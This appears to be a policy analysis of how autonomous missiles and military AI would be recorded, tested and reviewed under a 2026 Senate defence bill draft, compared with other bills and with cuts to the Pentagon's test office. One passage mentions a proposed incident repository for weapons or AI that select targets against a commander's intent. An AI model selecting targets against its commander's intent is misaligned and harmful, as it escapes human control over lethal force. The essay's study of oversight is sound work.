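A missile's sensor data are lost when it blows up, unless they are stored in a recorder that survives or transmitted first. Airliners carry crash-proof recorders, but a similar recorder would take up space and add weight in a missile. The alternative is to transmit the data before impact, if the missile can send as well as receive. As an invented example, suppose the missile sends a summary of five candidate targets, at 40 bytes each, ten times a second for the last 12 seconds. That comes to 24 kilobytes. Thermal images of 256 by 256 pixels,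 at two bytes a pixel and 50 images a second, would come to about 79 megabytes over the same period, more than 3,000 times as much. The summary would be much easier to send and would show what the seeker chose and how it scored the alternatives, but it would not contain enough data to rerun the decision. Jamming could block either transmission.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to require records of this kind by law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The weapons it covers would have to record target-selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an engagement. They would also need ways for people to intervene in or end the use of force at all stages of a mission.

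Both requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the intervention requirement also applies only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that a missile without a recall command complies because its design never included one.

The draft is unclear about whether it covers an ordinary long-range missile. One clause exempts weapons that home in on a target a person has individually designated, but only if their autonomous function does not involve "discrimination among potential targets". A missile whose seeker may have to choose between two aircraft seems not to qualify for this exemption. But the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that would meet it only because they seek a "target class" chosen by a person. This could exclude a missile sent after any fighter of one type, although Directive 3000.09 treats such a missile as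 autonomous.

A third clause, which may matter more for machine learning, extends the draft to AI used in lethal engagements to support validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it and working out how to attack it. This would plausibly cover a learned recogniser that helps a seeker find its target, even in a missile that is not legally autonomous. It would plausibly also cover software that labels a contact as hostile before the pilot fires. However, the clause joins the four functions with "and", so a lawyer could argue that it covers only software that supports all of them.

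Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft as writing the Pentagon's existing review process into law, but it would also change that process. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each stage. The draft would require approval only from the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defense secretary designates, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Each approval would expire after three years, so reviewers would have to re-examine a weapon whose software had changed. But a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would not need separate approval, and the Pentagon might put a retrained recogniser in that category.

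The testing rules are more demanding. The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Testers would have to look for unexpected behaviour, and the directive's requirement to test later changes to a weapon would become law. The rules would apply in full to weapons whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk to human life.

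The draft would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The Pentagon would have to record cases in which a weapon or AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. This could be very useful for missiles, because near misses are more common than destroyed airliners and would give earlier warning of a bad software version. But crews might never learn of a near miss unless the missile provided data on the possible targets its seeker had evaluated.

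Much of this wording appeared earlier in Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's bill was stricter on independence and openness. It would have required the test office to certify certain autonomous weapons before fielding, with retesting after any significant software update, and to publish its testing standards. The committee gave the job of approval to the Pentagon's research and engineering side, which also promotes new technology, and left out the requirement to publish standards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, *S. 4697* (2026), whose title also covers semi-autonomous weapons and so more clearly includes the missiles that air forces already own.

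The committee's draft also includes a broad escape clause, under which nothing in the section would prevent the rapid development and deployment of military AI in a national security crisis, conflict or war. Air forces fire most of their air-to-air missiles in those situations, so the Pentagon could invoke the clause when the rules mattered most.

According to Liang, the House version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account, but leaves most of the details to the department. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a "test and evaluation repository", but this would list test facilities, not incidents.

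The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, and the House committee approved its bill by 44 to 12, MeriTalk reports. The full House passed its version on 22 July. A day later, senators withdrew a motion to take up the Senate bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills, but its announcement does not list which provisions survived. The House released a text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything. None of these requirements was law at that point.

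### Secret reviews and a smaller test office

The Pentagon has become less open about its reviews of autonomous weapons as its interest in them has grown. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09, which was then more than six years old. By August 2023, DefenseScoop reports, an official would say only that reviews under the new version had started and that the details were classified. The department can publish the number of reviews without describing any weapon, as it did in 2019, and still keep a seeker's weaknesses secret, which it has good reasons to do.

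Publishing the senior reviews would reveal little about ordinary air-to-air missiles, which are exempt from them. The more useful documents would be the decisions to exempt particular missiles, the legal reviews and the test results for each software version. Congressional committees or cleared investigators could examine these without making them public. Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon group for autonomous warfare has dedicated staff to address civilian harm during development and testing, when officials can still change a seeker's thresholds.

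Independent testing is becoming harder to provide. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, just as the Senate committee proposed to give it more work. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) released on 8 December has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, but neither would replace the lost testers. If the office cannot check each retrained recogniser, the developer and the service buying the missile will do most of the testing. After a wrong shot, investigators would have to rely on test records kept by the organisations whose decisions they were examining.
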